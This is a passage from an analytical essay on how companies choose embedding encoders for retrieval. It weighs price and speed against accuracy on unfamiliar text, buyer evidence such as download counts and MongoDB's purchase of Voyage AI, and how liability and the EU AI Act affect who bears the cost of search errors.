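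Price and speed, by contrast, are easy to compare. In Sarı's test, Voyage 4 cost half as much as Voyage 4 Large and was not significantly less accurate. Microsoft (2026) leads its announcement of Microsoft Retriever 1, a search model for agents, with a sixfold cut in latency and a third fewer tokens for agents to read, and mentions higher recall after those. Sellers presumably advertise what they think customers want, but this is only indirect evidence of what customers do want.

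Companies can also make up for a weaker encoder with hybrid search or fine-tuning. MongoDB calls hybrid search the standard pattern for live systems, and Nvidia offers open weights and recipes for fine-tuning its models on a customer's own field. Both options make an encoder's out-of-the-box performance less important, and the companies that offer them also sell or release encoders.

An agent that searches again after a miss could narrow the gap further. The two encoders in the cost model, A and B, miss 20% and 10% of queries about new subjects. If each new search had the same independent chance of success, A would miss 0.8% of these queries after three searches and B would miss 0.1%, reducing B's advantage from 10 percentage points to 0.7.

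But failures on unfamiliar text are unlikely to be independent. If an encoder can't represent the name "Quelbrix", rewording the rest of the query won't help. Suppose half of each encoder's misses persist however the query is worded. After three searches, A still misses about 10% of the queries and B about 5%. Most of the remaining gap comes from terms that the encoder can't represent, and a keyword search may help more with those than a third attempt with the same embeddings.

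Zong, Saberi Movahed and Yang (2026), in *NVIDIA Nemotron embeddings for agentic search in OpenSearch*, tested this on BRIGHT, a benchmark of queries that require reasoning. They found that a small Nemotron 3.5 encoder improved nDCG@10 by up to 65% over BGE-M3. The advantage persisted when an agent could search several times, and the agent stopped after fewer steps with Nemotron.

Their headline comparison, 0.329 against 0.136, overstates the encoder's contribution. The higher score belongs to an agent that used hybrid search with Nemotron, and the lower one to a single embedding search with BGE-M3, so the encoder, the search method and the use of an agent all changed at once. BGE-M3 is also a weak baseline, as both independent tests showed. The experiment is good evidence that repeated searching doesn't make up for a poor encoder, but it doesn't show whether repeated searching erases the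 small differences between the leading encoders.

### What buyers choose

There is much less evidence about what companies buy than about what sellers say. The best figure comes from Sanchez and Dehnad, who report that people and programs downloaded BGE-M3 from Hugging Face 35.6 million times in the 30 days to August 15, 2026. BGE-M3 came 12th of 13 in their test and 19th of 25 in Sarı's, where one Perplexity encoder scored 0.698 to BGE-M3's 0.614 for about a third of the cost.

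This suggests that many users stay with a familiar free model instead of looking for the most accurate one. But download counts don't measure purchases. An automated system may download the same model thousands of times, and a download by a student or researcher counts as much as one by a bank. Some users may also have tested BGE-M3 on their own documents and found it good enough.

Other evidence shows demand for retrieval in general. Sanchez and Dehnad cite interviews in which practitioners said they preferred retrieval to fine-tuning a language model because they could update the documents easily and show users the sources. They also cite Databricks, which reported that use of vector databases on its platform had grown by 377% in a year. Databricks has a commercial interest in reporting growth, and neither source shows that customers choose encoders for robustness.

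MongoDB's evidence is a customer story about Tenali AI, whose software suggests answers to salespeople during calls. After Tenali moved to MongoDB's database and Voyage AI's encoders, its retrieval latency fell by 67%, and salespeople's use of its answers on live calls rose by more than 40%. MongoDB treats the increase as a sign of trust in the answers, but it could equally be due to the speed, since an answer is useless once the customer has changed the subject. Tenali also changed its database and encoder together, so their effects can't be separated.

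MongoDB paid $220 million for Voyage AI, which shows that a large company thought accurate retrieval was worth a lot. But MongoDB bought the whole business, including its researchers and customers, and can use the models to sell its database, so the price doesn't measure what users would pay for fewer errors on new data.

Surveys of concern about accuracy don't show whether buyers will pay for it. MongoDB quotes a 2026 McKinsey survey in which 74% of organizations identified inaccuracy as a risk of AI. An organization can recognize this risk and still choose the cheapest encoder, particularly if it can't tell which one is more accurate on its own documents.

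### When someone else bears the loss

The company that chooses an encoder often isn't the one harmed by its errors. Modi gives the example of a technician who asks a search tool how tightly to fasten an engine bolt. The repair firm pays for the tool, but the engine's owner may suffer the damage if the tool returns the figure for a different bolt.

MongoDB's argument implies that demand solves this problem. If hospitals and law firms hold back from AI because a wrong answer could hurt patients or clients, a seller who reduces that risk will win their business. Such customers have reputations to protect, and courts can make them pay damages, as the tribunal did with Air Canada. But MongoDB's announcement doesn't show that they pay more for robust encoders, and the argument works only if harm to others also hurts the buyer.

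In the cost model, Model B avoided 2,300 errors a year at $20 each, which saved $46,000. Suppose the company bears only $5 of each loss and its customers bear the other $15. B is then worth $11,500 a year to the company. If testing and installing B costs $20,000, the company will keep Model A based on the first year's figures, even though B would leave the company and its customers $26,000 better off in total that year.

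Liability can change that decision. If the company had to compensate customers for a share r of their losses, B would pay for itself in the first year when

2,300 × ($5 + r × $15) > $20,000

That is true once r is above about 25%. The actual share could be much lower, because few people will go to a tribunal over $15 and many customers will never find out that a search error caused their loss.

Contrary to MongoDB's view, the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust whether or not customers ask for it. A company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants will have to meet this requirement even if the employers who buy it care only about price, which gives the company a reason to ask encoder sellers for better evidence. But the requirements don't apply yet, and a good average score may be enough to meet them when they do.
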